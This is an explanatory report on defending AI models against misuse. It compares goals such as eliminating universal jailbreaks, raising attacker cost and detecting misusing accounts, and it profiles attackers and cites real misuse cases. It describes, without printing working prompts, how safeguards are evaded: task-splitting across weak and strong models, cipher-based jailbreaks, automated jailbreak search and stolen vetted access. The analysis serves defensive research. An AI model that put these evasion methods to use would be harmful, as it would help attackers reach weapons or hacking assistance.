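# Raising Attacker Cost or Eliminating Universal Jailbreaks: Goals for Defending AI Models Against Misuse

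## What are the three goals?

Companies that build advanced AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have to deal with misuse, which is when people use a model to do serious harm, for example to build a chemical weapon or break into computer systems. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving such help. They include training the model to refuse, automated filters, monitoring of users, and rules about who gets access. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Some jailbreaks use very long prompts and others use strange writing styles, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Researchers had described such attacks more than ten years earlier, but Anthropic still knew of no fully robust deep-learning model in production.

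Refusing whole subjects would be simpler, but too many honest people need them. A network engineer trying to repair software looks for the same flaws as an intruder trying to get in. Every safeguard therefore has to sort many ambiguous requests, and a stricter safeguard produces more false positives, meaning harmless requests or users that the system blocks or flags.

A developer defending a model against misuse can pursue three goals. It can try to keep anyone from finding a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons or hacking. It can make each harmful answer take more time and money until attackers give up. Or it can find and close the accounts of people misusing the model before they finish what they are doing.

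### One harmful request, step by step

When a user asks a commercial chatbot for help with one stage of making a toxic agent, the first barrier is the model itself, which its developer has trained to decline such requests. The model usually refuses a plainly worded question, but refusal training holds up badly against people who try to get around it. When Anthropic ran 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts against a 2024 version of Claude that had no other protection, the model blocked 14% of them.

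When a user tries a jailbreak, classifiers can block it. A classifier is a smaller automated system that reads a model's inputs, outputs or internal states and blocks or flags harmful exchanges. One classifier may stop the prompt before the model answers. Another may score the answer as the model writes it and cut it off partway. For the two larger models in its GPT-5.6 family, OpenAI added classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity during generation (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). What the user sees after a block varies. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, hands the request to a weaker model and notifies the user.

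Classifiers miss some harmful requests, so Anthropic sets them to trigger on some requests that are probably innocent as well. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this band of requests the "safety margin". A jailbreak that works only on requests in the safety margin unlocks something the developer never thought dangerous.

If the jailbreak goes further and the user gets a real answer, the exchange may still leave a record. Records matter because some misuse can't be recognized from any single request. A user might send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one works. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes a subtler example, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and, in a later one, about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question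 could come from a professional doing their job.

How long developers should keep such records is still disputed. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, even for business customers whose contracts had previously ruled out any retention. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that the company dropped the requirement less than three months later. Financial, healthcare and legal firms had been unable to adopt the models under it. OpenAI had meanwhile previewed a system meant to detect misuse across conversations without keeping the data.

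Where records exist, automated systems search them later and flag suspicious patterns, which a person may then review. Under the June policy, Anthropic's staff could not by default read a business customer's stored conversations. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) allowed a small set of approved reviewers to read them through a controlled process, for instance after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access.

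The last step is closing the account. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* lists three measures that may follow a violation: disabling the account, banning the same user's other accounts, and trying to detect and stop attempts to open new ones. Without the second and third measures, a banned attacker would need little more than a new email address to return.

### What would count as success

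A developer that wants to eliminate universal jailbreaks succeeds if nobody can find one. Testing can't prove that none exists, because it can't cover every technique anyone might invent, though finding a single universal jailbreak shows that the developer has failed. The most a developer can report is that a certain number of skilled people searched for a certain number of hours and found none. A developer can meet this goal even if the model still has narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one or a few specific behaviours and little else.

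Raising cost succeeds when each harmful answer costs more than the attacker will pay. Two different expenses go into that figure. Search cost is the time or money needed to find a working jailbreak, and whoever finds it pays once. Per-query effort is the time or money needed for each further harmful answer. If *S* is the search cost, *q* the per-query effort and *n* the number of answers a project needs, then

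total cost = *S* + *nq*, and cost per answer = *S*/*n* + *q*.

Suppose a technique takes 40 hours to find and ten minutes to apply each time, and the project needs 60 answers. The attacker spends 50 hours, or 50 minutes per answer. If the finder posts the technique on a forum, the search time *S* drops to almost nothing for everybody who reads the post, and the same project takes them ten hours. A long search therefore protects the model only while finders keep quiet or until the developer repairs the hole, whereas every user of the technique must spend the per-query effort.

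FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley that tests AI systems, measures safeguards by attacker cost. "Every frontier AI model has a price to break," according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), and the group estimates that price as the dollars an attacker with FAR.AI's tools would spend to find one universal jailbreak. The estimate does not cover the work of using the jailbreak afterwards. The group also points out that an attacker whom one model refuses will probably try several others. If the price is high for one model but not for its competitors, the attacker may only go elsewhere, which helps the developer more than the public.

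Account-level detection means finding misuse from patterns in the activity of one user, or several linked users, over time. It succeeds when the developer closes the misusing accounts before the attacker finishes the project. As an illustration, monitoring that catches a user after ten days would stop a six-week project but not a two-day one. The defence can still work if the model gives some harmful answers, provided the attacker needs more of them. OpenAI reasons this way in the GPT-5.6 card, arguing that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps and that an attacker who completes one should still meet barriers at the others. If the attacker needs only one more answer, closing the account afterwards is too late.

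### What "universal" means in practice

Reports on whether anyone has broken a model usually depend on what counts as a "universal" jailbreak, and people use different tests for that.

Anthropic's research paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) defines a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach that reliably bypasses safeguards on "the vast majority of queries in a specific domain" and draws out highly detailed harmful information. Anthropic's first bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for weaknesses they report, applied a stricter rule. Participants received ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An automated grader passed an answer if it scored at least half as high as the answer a model without safeguards would have given. A jailbreak had to pass on all ten questions to count as universal. Nine of the 113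 reports passed on more than six, and none passed on all ten. A jailbreak that passed on nine would arguably have met the paper's written definition but failed the bounty's test.

Getting detailed answers to every question does not always count as a universal jailbreak. In February 2025 Anthropic ran a public demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons, and four entrants got detailed answers to all eight. The company judged that only one had used a universal jailbreak. It considered a second borderline because that entrant had to feed in parts of the answer to pass the last question and substantially rework the prompt for some others. It ruled that the remaining two did not meet the contest's criteria. Anthropic seems to have looked for a single technique that carried over from question to question without much fresh work. A later Anthropic paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*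 (2026), kept the half-detail threshold and again used eight questions, but spread them over several categories of harm.

FAR.AI's test sets a lower threshold and uses many more requests. For the technical report *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) wrote 72 harmful requests for each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. A technique is universal for a given model and domain if it succeeds on at least 75% of that domain's requests, which is 54 of the 72. (Elsewhere the report and FAR.AI's announcement give the threshold as more than 75%, which would be 55.) An answer counts only if automated graders find that it complies, is relevant and contains enough of the harmful content. The testers excluded methods that adapt to the target's replies, so each technique is fixed in advance and must work more or less unchanged.

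A jailbreak can fail on 18 of a domain's requests and still meet the 75% bar for being called universal. Half of each domain's requests fall into six subdomains of six requests each, so a technique could fail on every one of those requests in three subdomains and still count as universal if it succeeded on everything else. Such a jailbreak would be much less useful to an attacker whose plan depends on one of those three subdomains.

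Anthropic's 2026 statements don't give a count. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes a universal jailbreak as a method that very broadly bypasses the safeguards, "unblocking a wide range of cyber capabilities", but how wide is a matter of judgement. Anthropic's draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, which followed in the summer, treats universality as a matter of degree. Breadth is one of four scores that add up to a severity level, and a technique that works on only a single vulnerability gets zero for it. This looks more sensible than a fixed count, since an attacker gains almost nothing when a technique goes from 53 successes to 54.

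The two tests can disagree about the same technique. Suppose a technique gets good enough answers to nine of the bounty's ten questions and to 61 of FAR.AI's 72 requests in one domain. It is not universal under the bounty's rule, which requires all ten, but it is universal under FAR.AI's, with seven requests to spare. Such disagreements need not be rare. If a technique had an 85% chance of working on each request, independently of the others, it would pass all ten bounty questions about 20% of the time (0.85 to the tenth power) and meet FAR.AI's threshold about 99% of the time. Real questions also differ in difficulty, and under an all-or-nothing rule a single hard question can decide the outcome. In Anthropic's bounty, more than 30 reports passed on the easiest question and only four on the hardest.

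A strict rule for what counts as a universal jailbreak, such as ten out of ten, makes it easier for a developer to announce that nobody found one. A looser rule, such as three-quarters, makes it easier for an outside tester to announce that somebody did.

### Anthropic's combined aim

The goals are compatible, and Anthropic has said that it pursues a mixture of them. On 12 June 2026, a US government directive led the company to suspend Fable 5. In its statement on the directive that day, Anthropic wrote that it had aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or, if universal, very expensive to produce, and to add monitoring that would "quickly detect and shut down any successful attacks".

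That formula gives up the strict goal of eliminating every universal jailbreak. Anthropic suspects that perfect resistance is "not currently possible for any model provider" and thinks somebody will likely find universal jailbreaks eventually. On 30 June it again called it "probably impossible" to make any AI model fully robust, and compared AI models to ordinary software, which is never immune to vulnerabilities. The company instead tries to make universal jailbreaks very hard to find, and monitors for attackers who put in the effort.

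The parts of the mixture can reinforce each other. An attacker who has only narrow jailbreaks must find a new one for each kind of help. In the earlier illustration, a project with six distinct stages would take 250 hours instead of 50 if every stage needed its own 40-hour search. The real increase would probably be smaller, because a narrow jailbreak may well take less time to find. Each failed attempt also gives the classifiers another chance to flag the account. OpenAI describes similar layers of defense for its Astra model: trained refusals, classifiers, and offline detection with "threat disruption".

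However, a combined aim is harder to check than any of its parts. Under Anthropic's formula, neither a narrow jailbreak nor a universal one that took enough work to find counts as a failure. The statement gives no figure for "very expensive" or deadline for "quickly", so an outsider who breaks the safeguards cannot tell from it whether the defence failed or worked as intended.

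## Who are the attackers, and what can they spend?

Whether a jailbreak is "very expensive" depends on the attacker's resources. The four people who got answers to every question in Anthropic's February 2025 demonstration needed an average of 50 hours each, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). Someone with five free hours a week would need ten weeks to do that much work, while a state agency could assign it to one employee and expect a result within two weeks. Developers therefore write threat models, which describe who might misuse a model, for what purpose and how.

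### Whom developers set out to stop

In May 2025 Anthropic introduced protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, for models that might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The protections were aimed at individuals or groups with a basic background in science or engineering. Anthropic expected such people to need dozens of answers over weeks or months.

Anthropic aimed to put "significant obstacles" in the most likely paths to harm rather than to stop every attacker. It acknowledged that its protection was weaker against attackers who need only a little guidance or who take a different approach to the weapon. For instance, a non-expert might get a full plan in a short time and carry it out without further help. Anthropic thought this was less likely but was not confident. In a companion report, it described its security for model weights, the numbers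 that make up a trained model, as protection against attackers without state backing.

Anthropic rewrote the policy behind these protections on 24 February 2026. Under the old policy, it had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic now commits to some measures regardless of what its competitors do, and recommends stricter ones for the whole industry without committing to them itself. The ASL-3 protections remain its minimum for models that could help make known chemical or biological weapons.

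Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since 8 July 2026, ties each level of model capability to a level of attacker. For known weapons, the attacker is still someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree. For novel weapons, it is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, which could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists in the world able to do the work. The policy considers attackers backed by leading states only when models can automate the work of whole research teams. Anthropic had begun to consider stronger attackers by March 2025, when it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes (Anthropic, 2026, version history).

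Anthropic does not commit to matching stronger attackers with stronger safeguards. For known weapons, it expects to meet its own recommendation to the industry. For novel weapons, it recommends safeguards strong enough that even well-resourced, well-staffed attackers would be "unlikely to reliably jailbreak models", but its own plan is to extend protections "at least as strong" as ASL-3 to more kinds of request and to advise policymakers on early detection. It could carry out that plan with a defence no stronger than ASL-3, which it designed for amateurs.

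The difference matters more as models improve. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, a model the general public cannot use, Anthropic judged that it does not cross the novel-weapons threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It expected the less capable Sonnet 5 to give only limited help to people who could not otherwise make such weapons, and was unsure how much the model might speed up people who already have expertise.

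Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, partly because sophisticated actors can disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain active chemical and biological weapons programmes. In August the company unblocked most everyday health and teaching questions, but it still blocks those on virology, toxicology and molecular design.

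Other developers' published thresholds also centre on weak attackers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, compared its members' rules on hacking in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). It found that the rules focus mostly on low-skilled attackers and generally set no thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced groups. Amazon's threshold describes a moderately skilled person with an undergraduate-level understanding of hacking. Google DeepMind's doesn't specify a type of attacker. A model reaches it by giving enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". OpenAI's argument that severe harm takes a chain of successful steps also depends on the attacker being unable to do most of those steps without the model.

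Developers justify this focus by uplift, meaning how much more an attacker can do with a model than with the tools already available. On weapons, the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes particular concern that people with few resources could gain abilities once limited to a small number of well-resourced actors. A state laboratory that employs specialists gains little from a model that knows less than they do. That reasoning is sound for such a model, but Anthropic says that Fable 5 already outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks. The Forum also concedes that the skilled hacking groups missing from the thresholds may be the most capable of causing great harm.

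### Four attackers compared

Most attackers fall into four categories. Hobbyists want to see whether a model can be broken and don't plan to hurt anyone. Lone attackers want to kill many people. Criminal groups want money, and states want intelligence or weapons. Hobbyists and lone attackers are usually low-resource attackers, with little money, few accounts and limited skill, while criminal groups and states are high-resource attackers. The entries below are rough judgements, and the sums of money are illustrative.

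| | Curious hobbyist | Lone person intent on mass harm | Criminal group | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money (illustrative) | Under $100 | A few thousand dollars | $100,000 or more, if the expected return is larger | Millions of dollars |
| Time | Spare evenings | Months | Weeks, for as long as it pays | Years |
| Subject knowledge | Usually little | Often basic, occasionally expert | Good on hacking and fraud, poor on biology | Specialists in whatever it needs |
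| Jailbreaking skill | From none to excellent | Usually low | Moderate, and able to buy more | Able to hire or train experts |
| Accounts | One or two | A few | Dozens or more, many of them stolen | Thousands, through intermediaries |
| Fear of being identified | Low | Very high until the attack | Moderate | Low for its staff, higher for the programme |

A criminal group's budget depends on what it expects to earn. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking group that tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for data it took from a single victim. A group with that sort of income could treat a jailbreak costing tens of thousands of dollars as an ordinary business expense, while a hobbyist would have no proceeds to cover it.

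Attackers also vary widely in how many accounts they use. Anthropic attributes one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, who were copying Claude's abilities into their own models. The case didn't involve building a weapon, but it shows how many accounts a wealthy organisation can obtain. When Anthropic banned that pool, the operators moved their traffic to another.

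Fear of being identified is harder to compare, because the attackers stand to lose different things. A hobbyist risks losing an account. A lone attacker has no colleague to take over, so one report to the police can end his plan. Criminals want to stay out of prison, but they are not always careful. One member of an extortion ring whose operations Anthropic disrupted left his own server address and several passwords exposed. A state employee working from home territory has little reason to fear arrest, but his superiors may badly want to keep a weapons programme secret. One researcher on a state-backed toxin project had Claude help write quarterly progress reports and told it to keep the descriptions of the proteins vague.

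### Knowing the subject and knowing how to jailbreak

Subject knowledge and jailbreaking skill are separate abilities, and few people have both. A virologist may know exactly what to ask but not how to get the question past a classifier, while a talented jailbreaker may get detailed chemistry out of a model but be unable to spot the errors in it.

The 2025 demonstration shows how much the second problem matters. An automated grader scored contestants' answers, and they needed at least 40 rounds of its feedback on the sixth question. A real attacker has no such grader and has to judge the answer from their own knowledge, ask someone who knows, or try it out. The jailbreaks also usually produced less detailed answers than the same kind of model gave without safeguards, although Anthropic notes that contestants had no reason to keep improving an answer once it passed.

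Attackers who can copy a jailbreaking technique need little jailbreaking skill of their own. Suppose that out of 10,000 would-be attackers, 100 know enough biology, 100 are good at jailbreaking, and the two skills are independent. Only about one person has both. If a skilled stranger posts a working technique, all 100 who know enough biology can try it. A capable model may then give some of the others much of the biology they lack, which is the danger ASL-3 was meant to address.

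Attackers can easily copy a jailbreak when refusal training is a model's only protection. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that many effective universal jailbreaks against such models are public and widely known. It knew of no public universal jailbreak since May 2025 for its own models with ASL-3 classifiers. The firms it pays to monitor criminal forums had found none circulating privately either, but Anthropic acknowledged that they might not have gained access to the places where such jailbreaks are shared.

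An attacker who can't copy a technique may try to buy one. Anthropic considers this unlikely to work because the seller would have to find customers who won't report the jailbreak, even though Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new universal one, and a large black-market purchase would increase the buyer's risk of detection. These obstacles are serious for the lone attacker in the table, who has a few thousand dollars and could be caught by an undercover investigator posing as a seller. A state could easily outbid the bounty. A seller could also charge each of many customers much less than $45,000, though every extra customer makes a leak more likely.

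An attacker who buys a technique still has to do some work to use it. Even contestants who had answered seven of the eight questions needed at least three more hours to answer the last one. The buyer may also lack the skill to repair the technique if the developer changes its classifiers a week later.

Some routes require no jailbreak. Anthropic exempts certain vetted users from its classifiers, so an attacker might pose as a trustworthy customer or steal one's access. Anthropic called this route unlikely overall, "though not implausible". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports, citing the company's August risk report, that Anthropic's contractors also used models without those filters for eleven months.

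### Who has misused models so far

The attackers whom developers catch differ considerably from the amateur weapon-maker in the ASL-3 threat model. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic disrupted operations by suspected state groups, criminals, spyware vendors, propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group used AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it.

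In hacking, the differences between the types of attacker in the table are shrinking. A single French-speaking activist targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations and broke into at least 14. The activist ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that give a customer's software paid access to a model, so somebody else paid and appeared to be responsible. At least two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group were undergraduates. Anthropic concludes that sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind an operation.

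Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The least skilled users employed about 16 distinct attack techniques on average, and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic rated 33% of the users as medium risk or higher in the first half of the period and 56% in the second, though changes in what its monitoring detects could account for part of that rise. Still, threat models that assume a lone hacker can do only what one person could do without AI now look out of date.

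The people who sought help with conventional weapons already had expertise. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, and split the work across sessions so that no single session revealed the aim. The safeguards blocked many requests, but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong.

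Anthropic's five biological cases all involve working scientists, and the company does not claim that any of them intended harm. One researcher spent weeks planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals. Classifiers on the stronger models blocked such work, so the researcher used two of Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. In two other cases, scientists redesigned toxins and venoms with little interference. Anthropic had designed its biology classifier to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, not to stop experts working on new compounds, so a better jailbreak defence would have made no difference. Anthropic concludes that the most advanced biological abilities are safe to offer only to users it has vetted.

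Threat reports count only detected misuse, and some attackers are easier to detect than others. A person who openly asks for a weapon is easy to spot and, as Anthropic points out, often not very sophisticated, but an expert with a plausible research project may never attract attention. Misuse also goes unrecorded when attackers move to another company's model. One platform serving virologists, many with ties to military or civilian institutions, automatically used a competitor's more permissive model for questions that Claude would refuse.

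The published cases can't give proportions either. Anthropic chose the September cases because they were notable or new, and says they are not typical misuse. The 832 hacking accounts are the subset of banned accounts that Anthropic had enough detail to assess thoroughly. Both sets involve only one company's models.

None of the five biological cases involves the kind of attacker Anthropic had in mind when it designed the ASL-3 protections, a lone amateur trying to make a biological weapon. Such people may be very rare, the safeguards may turn them away early, or Anthropic may fail to recognize them. Apart from one case of illicit copying, none of the misuse in the September report involved Anthropic's strongest models, those of the Fable or Mythos class. Anthropic credits these models' safeguards for the absence of malicious hacking, but attackers who succeeded without being noticed would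 also be missing from the report.

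## Why give universal jailbreaks priority?

Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks mainly because the attacker it had in mind when designing its ASL-3 protections, an amateur trying to make a weapon, would need a lot of help. When it introduced the protections in May 2025, it said explicitly that they did not aim to defend against non-universal jailbreaks. Its reasoning is that a serious project takes many correct answers, and a universal jailbreak can supply nearly all of them after a single search. Once the technique is public, other attackers can use it without searching for their own.

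Giving universal jailbreaks priority is also practical. According to Anthropic, every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to non-universal jailbreaks, so a developer who promised to eliminate those as well would fail immediately.

### Many answers from one technique

Anthropic's view that attackers need many answers comes largely from biosecurity specialists, including staff of the consultancy Deloitte and the research group SecureBio. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes making such weapons as failure-prone work that takes a lot of knowledge and skill. On this view, most of the danger a model could add comes from helping with long processes that raise repeated questions. Anthropic therefore did not design the protections to withhold single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent, though they often withhold them anyway.

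Sharma and colleagues, who developed Anthropic's original classifiers, list three conditions for giving a non-expert significant help. The answers must be reliable, because a non-expert usually can't check them. The model must help with the vast majority of the questions that come up, and its answers must be detailed and specific. A universal jailbreak meets all three, though partly because the researchers define it that way. With a narrow jailbreak, a novice might get good answers on six stages of a ten-stage process but be unable to build the weapon because they can't work out the other four.

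An attacker can also copy a universal jailbreak without understanding it. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, gives the example of "Do Anything Now", a block of text from ChatGPT's early days that users could add to almost any forbidden question to get an answer. When Anthropic first committed to the ASL-3 standard, universal jailbreaks were still easy for almost anyone to use, and the company saw its task as ending that. In May 2025 it predicted that a highly effective universal jailbreak would be publicly available on no more than 10 to 20% of days. As of February 2026, Anthropic knew of no days when one had been, although fixing the jailbreaks that testers had reported privately had taken longer than it hoped. Many of the known jailbreaks exploited overlapping weaknesses, so fixing one may also block others that nobody has found yet.

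### The cost model

The cost formula from the start of this report can be extended to compare the two kinds of jailbreak. Let *F* be the search cost of a universal jailbreak and *m* the per-query effort (*S* and *q* in the earlier formula), and let *n* again be the number of answers a project needs. An attacker without a universal jailbreak has to find a narrow one for each answer, at a cost of *c* each time. Then

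effort with a universal jailbreak = *F* + *n* × *m*

effort with narrow jailbreaks = *n* × *c*

Suppose that *F* is 40 hours, *m* is two minutes and *c* is an hour and a half. A project that needs 200 answers takes about 47 hours with a universal jailbreak and 300 hours with narrow ones. If the finder publishes the universal jailbreak, anyone who copies it needs only about 7 hours. The table applies the same illustrative figures to smaller projects.

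| Answers needed | Attacker finds a universal jailbreak | Attacker copies a public one | Attacker finds a narrow jailbreak for each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 hours | 20 minutes | 15 hours |
| 50 | 42 hours | 1.7 hours | 75 hours |
| 200 | 47 hours | 6.7 hours | 300 hours |

For an attacker who has to do the searching, a universal jailbreak takes less work than narrow ones once *n* exceeds *F*/(*c* − *m*), which is about 27 answers here. Anthropic expects its amateur to need dozens of answers, not hundreds, and at 50 answers a universal jailbreak saves less than half the work. Someone who copies a universal jailbreak does only one forty-fifth of the work of someone who relies on narrow jailbreaks, whatever the size of the project. The case for priority therefore depends more on techniques spreading than on projects being long, and a developer who repairs a universal jailbreak before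 it spreads prevents most of the damage.

Finding a universal jailbreak may soon take few hours of human work. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has built a fully automated method, called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, that develops universal jailbreaks even when the attacker sees only whether the system blocked each input.

The two minutes per answer is the least certain number in the example. In Anthropic's 2025 demonstration, the last question took even the fastest participant three hours. At that rate, 200 answers would take 600 hours on top of the search, twice as long as the narrow route. The contest questions may have been unusually hard, but a technique that needs that much rework each time hardly deserves priority, even if it eventually gets every answer. A developer can therefore gain a good deal by raising *m*, without eliminating universal jailbreaks.

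Gaps in a technique's coverage also add to a copier's work. Suppose the public technique works on only three-quarters of the 200 questions, roughly FAR.AI's threshold for calling it universal. A copier spends 7 hours trying it on all of them, then another 75 finding narrow jailbreaks for the remaining 50. The total is about 82 hours, up from 7 if the technique worked on every question, and a copier with no jailbreaking skill can't finish.

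On the other hand, the 300-hour figure is probably too high, because a narrow jailbreak may work on several closely related questions. If each jailbreak covered five questions, the attacker would need only 40 searches and about 65 hours, which is not much more than the 47 hours for an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak.

### When one answer is enough

In the example, narrow jailbreaks take less time than a universal one if the attacker needs fewer than about 27 answers, and some attackers need far fewer. The processes that Anthropic's specialists described often have one or more bottlenecks. If an attacker can manage everything except the bottleneck, a narrow jailbreak that gets the model to help with that step is as good as a universal one, and in the example it takes an hour and a half.

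This is most likely to describe an expert, or a hacker who already has tools and needs one more way in. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks allows for such cases. The company can raise a jailbreak's rating because of a single output, such as a critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.

Anthropic said in 2025, and again in February 2026, that amateurs may not need long conversations either. Its fallback argument is that the classifiers try to block every dangerous request, including those from people who need only brief guidance. A developer that gives universal jailbreaks priority can still defend against narrow ones, but its extra testing and repair work goes to the universal ones, which helps an attacker who needs only one answer.

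### Splitting a task into harmless pieces

Some attackers don't have to jailbreak the strongest model. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tried to use AI models to write programs with a deliberate security flaw. The strong models they tested, from the Claude 3 family, refused. The weaker open models mostly complied but often wrote programs that didn't work. So the researchers asked a strong model for ordinary, secure code and had a weak model add the flaw. Across 300 test cases, Claude 3 Opus combined with Llama 2 70B succeeded 43% of the time, while neither model alone exceeded about 3%.

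The gain depended heavily on which models were paired. Mixtral, another open model, succeeded in 25% of cases alone, and adding Claude 3 Opus raised that only to 31%. GPT-4 rather than security professionals judged the results, and the exercises were at the level of an advanced programming class. These models are long out of date, so the percentages are only of historical interest. But the strong model never produced anything harmful, so perfect resistance to jailbreaks would have made no difference. The combinations generally succeeded more often as the weak and strong models improved.

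Whoever splits a task has to know which pieces to ask for. A novice may not know the steps, and an expert who does know them needs less help. This is probably the best reason to think that splitting threatens the ASL-3 argument less than it first appears to, but it is weaker now that models can do some of the splitting. In a second set of experiments, Jones and colleagues had the weak model propose harmless tasks related to the goal, passed them to the strong model, and gave the weak model the solutions to work from.

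*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tested a similar arrangement on questions that the attacker can't answer alone. A weak model split each question into parts, a strong model answered them, and the weak model combined the answers. The attacker gained only modestly on hacking questions, and less than on biology questions. The larger gain on biology is a problem for the argument for prioritizing universal jailbreaks, which developers make mainly about biology.

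Researchers have since moved from questions to whole tasks that AI agents carry out. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) used 253 harmful tasks built for the study, and an automatic system split each into three to nine pieces, six on average. No piece was supposed to contain both a capability and the details that make it harmful. Three separate models then judged whether each piece looked harmless on its own, and people checked a sample of 150. But the researchers designed the tasks to split well, so the benchmark doesn't show how many real attacks could be divided this way.

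*Magnet* (2026) tested the idea on nine models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. An expert split the tasks into pieces, and each piece went to a fresh session that received only the finished work it needed from earlier ones. No session contained the whole aim. The test realistically represents an attacker with expertise, but it is weaker evidence about a novice, who would have to get the plan from somewhere else.

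Stricter refusals are a poor defense against attackers who split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests, because honest users send many of the same requests. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) explains that blocking such a request may harm an honest user, while allowing it may give the attacker a piece they need. The developer has to connect requests over time, but the attacker can spread them over accounts that the developer cannot link. Anthropic considers it unlikely that anyone would get significant help with a weapon through innocent-looking questions, because it designed its classifiers to limit such tactics. Its near-total block on biology questions at Fable 5's launch made splitting harder, but it also considerably hindered honest biologists.

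Splitting also avoids the search cost *F*. Suppose it triples the number of questions in the 200-answer project, and that writing each question and combining its answer with the others takes five minutes. The project then takes 50 hours, about as long as it would if the attacker had to find a universal jailbreak and then use it. The developer also has no jailbreak to find and fix.

### Do jailbreaks make the answers worse?

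So far the cost model has treated every answer as equally good. But many jailbreaks make the model's answers worse, and if that damage were large and unavoidable, a novice would gain little even from a universal jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from Anthropic, measured the damage using GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of them correctly. Under two techniques that scatter a request in fragments and disguise the reply, its score fell to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other, not far above the 25% it would get by guessing.

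Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave this loss its name and a formula:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy

By that formula, Claude Opus 4 loses about 34% of its normal accuracy under one technique and about 56% under the other. Nikolić and colleagues count only the questions that the jailbroken model answers, so that a refusal isn't scored as a wrong answer.

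Scoring real weapons advice takes rare expertise, so researchers tested jailbreaks on harmless questions that they had made models refuse. They instructed or trained some models to decline mathematics or biology, and for another test they reworded school mathematics problems to mention things like bombs. They then jailbroke the models and checked the answers against the known solutions. Some of the eight techniques barely reduced accuracy. Others, which had a second model rewrite the request, reduced accuracy on mathematics by up to 92%, though they often got past the refusal just as well.

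That variation limits how much the average can reassure developers. Attackers can pick the working jailbreak that reduces the model's ability the least, and once somebody publishes it, everyone else can use it too. Anthropic drew a similar conclusion from the GPQA results, warning that attackers could probably develop new techniques that preserve more of a model's ability.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five science benchmarks, mostly in biology. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost only 7.7% when it was allowed to reason at length. Many of the jailbreaks hide the request in a cipher,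 and the stronger models were better at decoding it.

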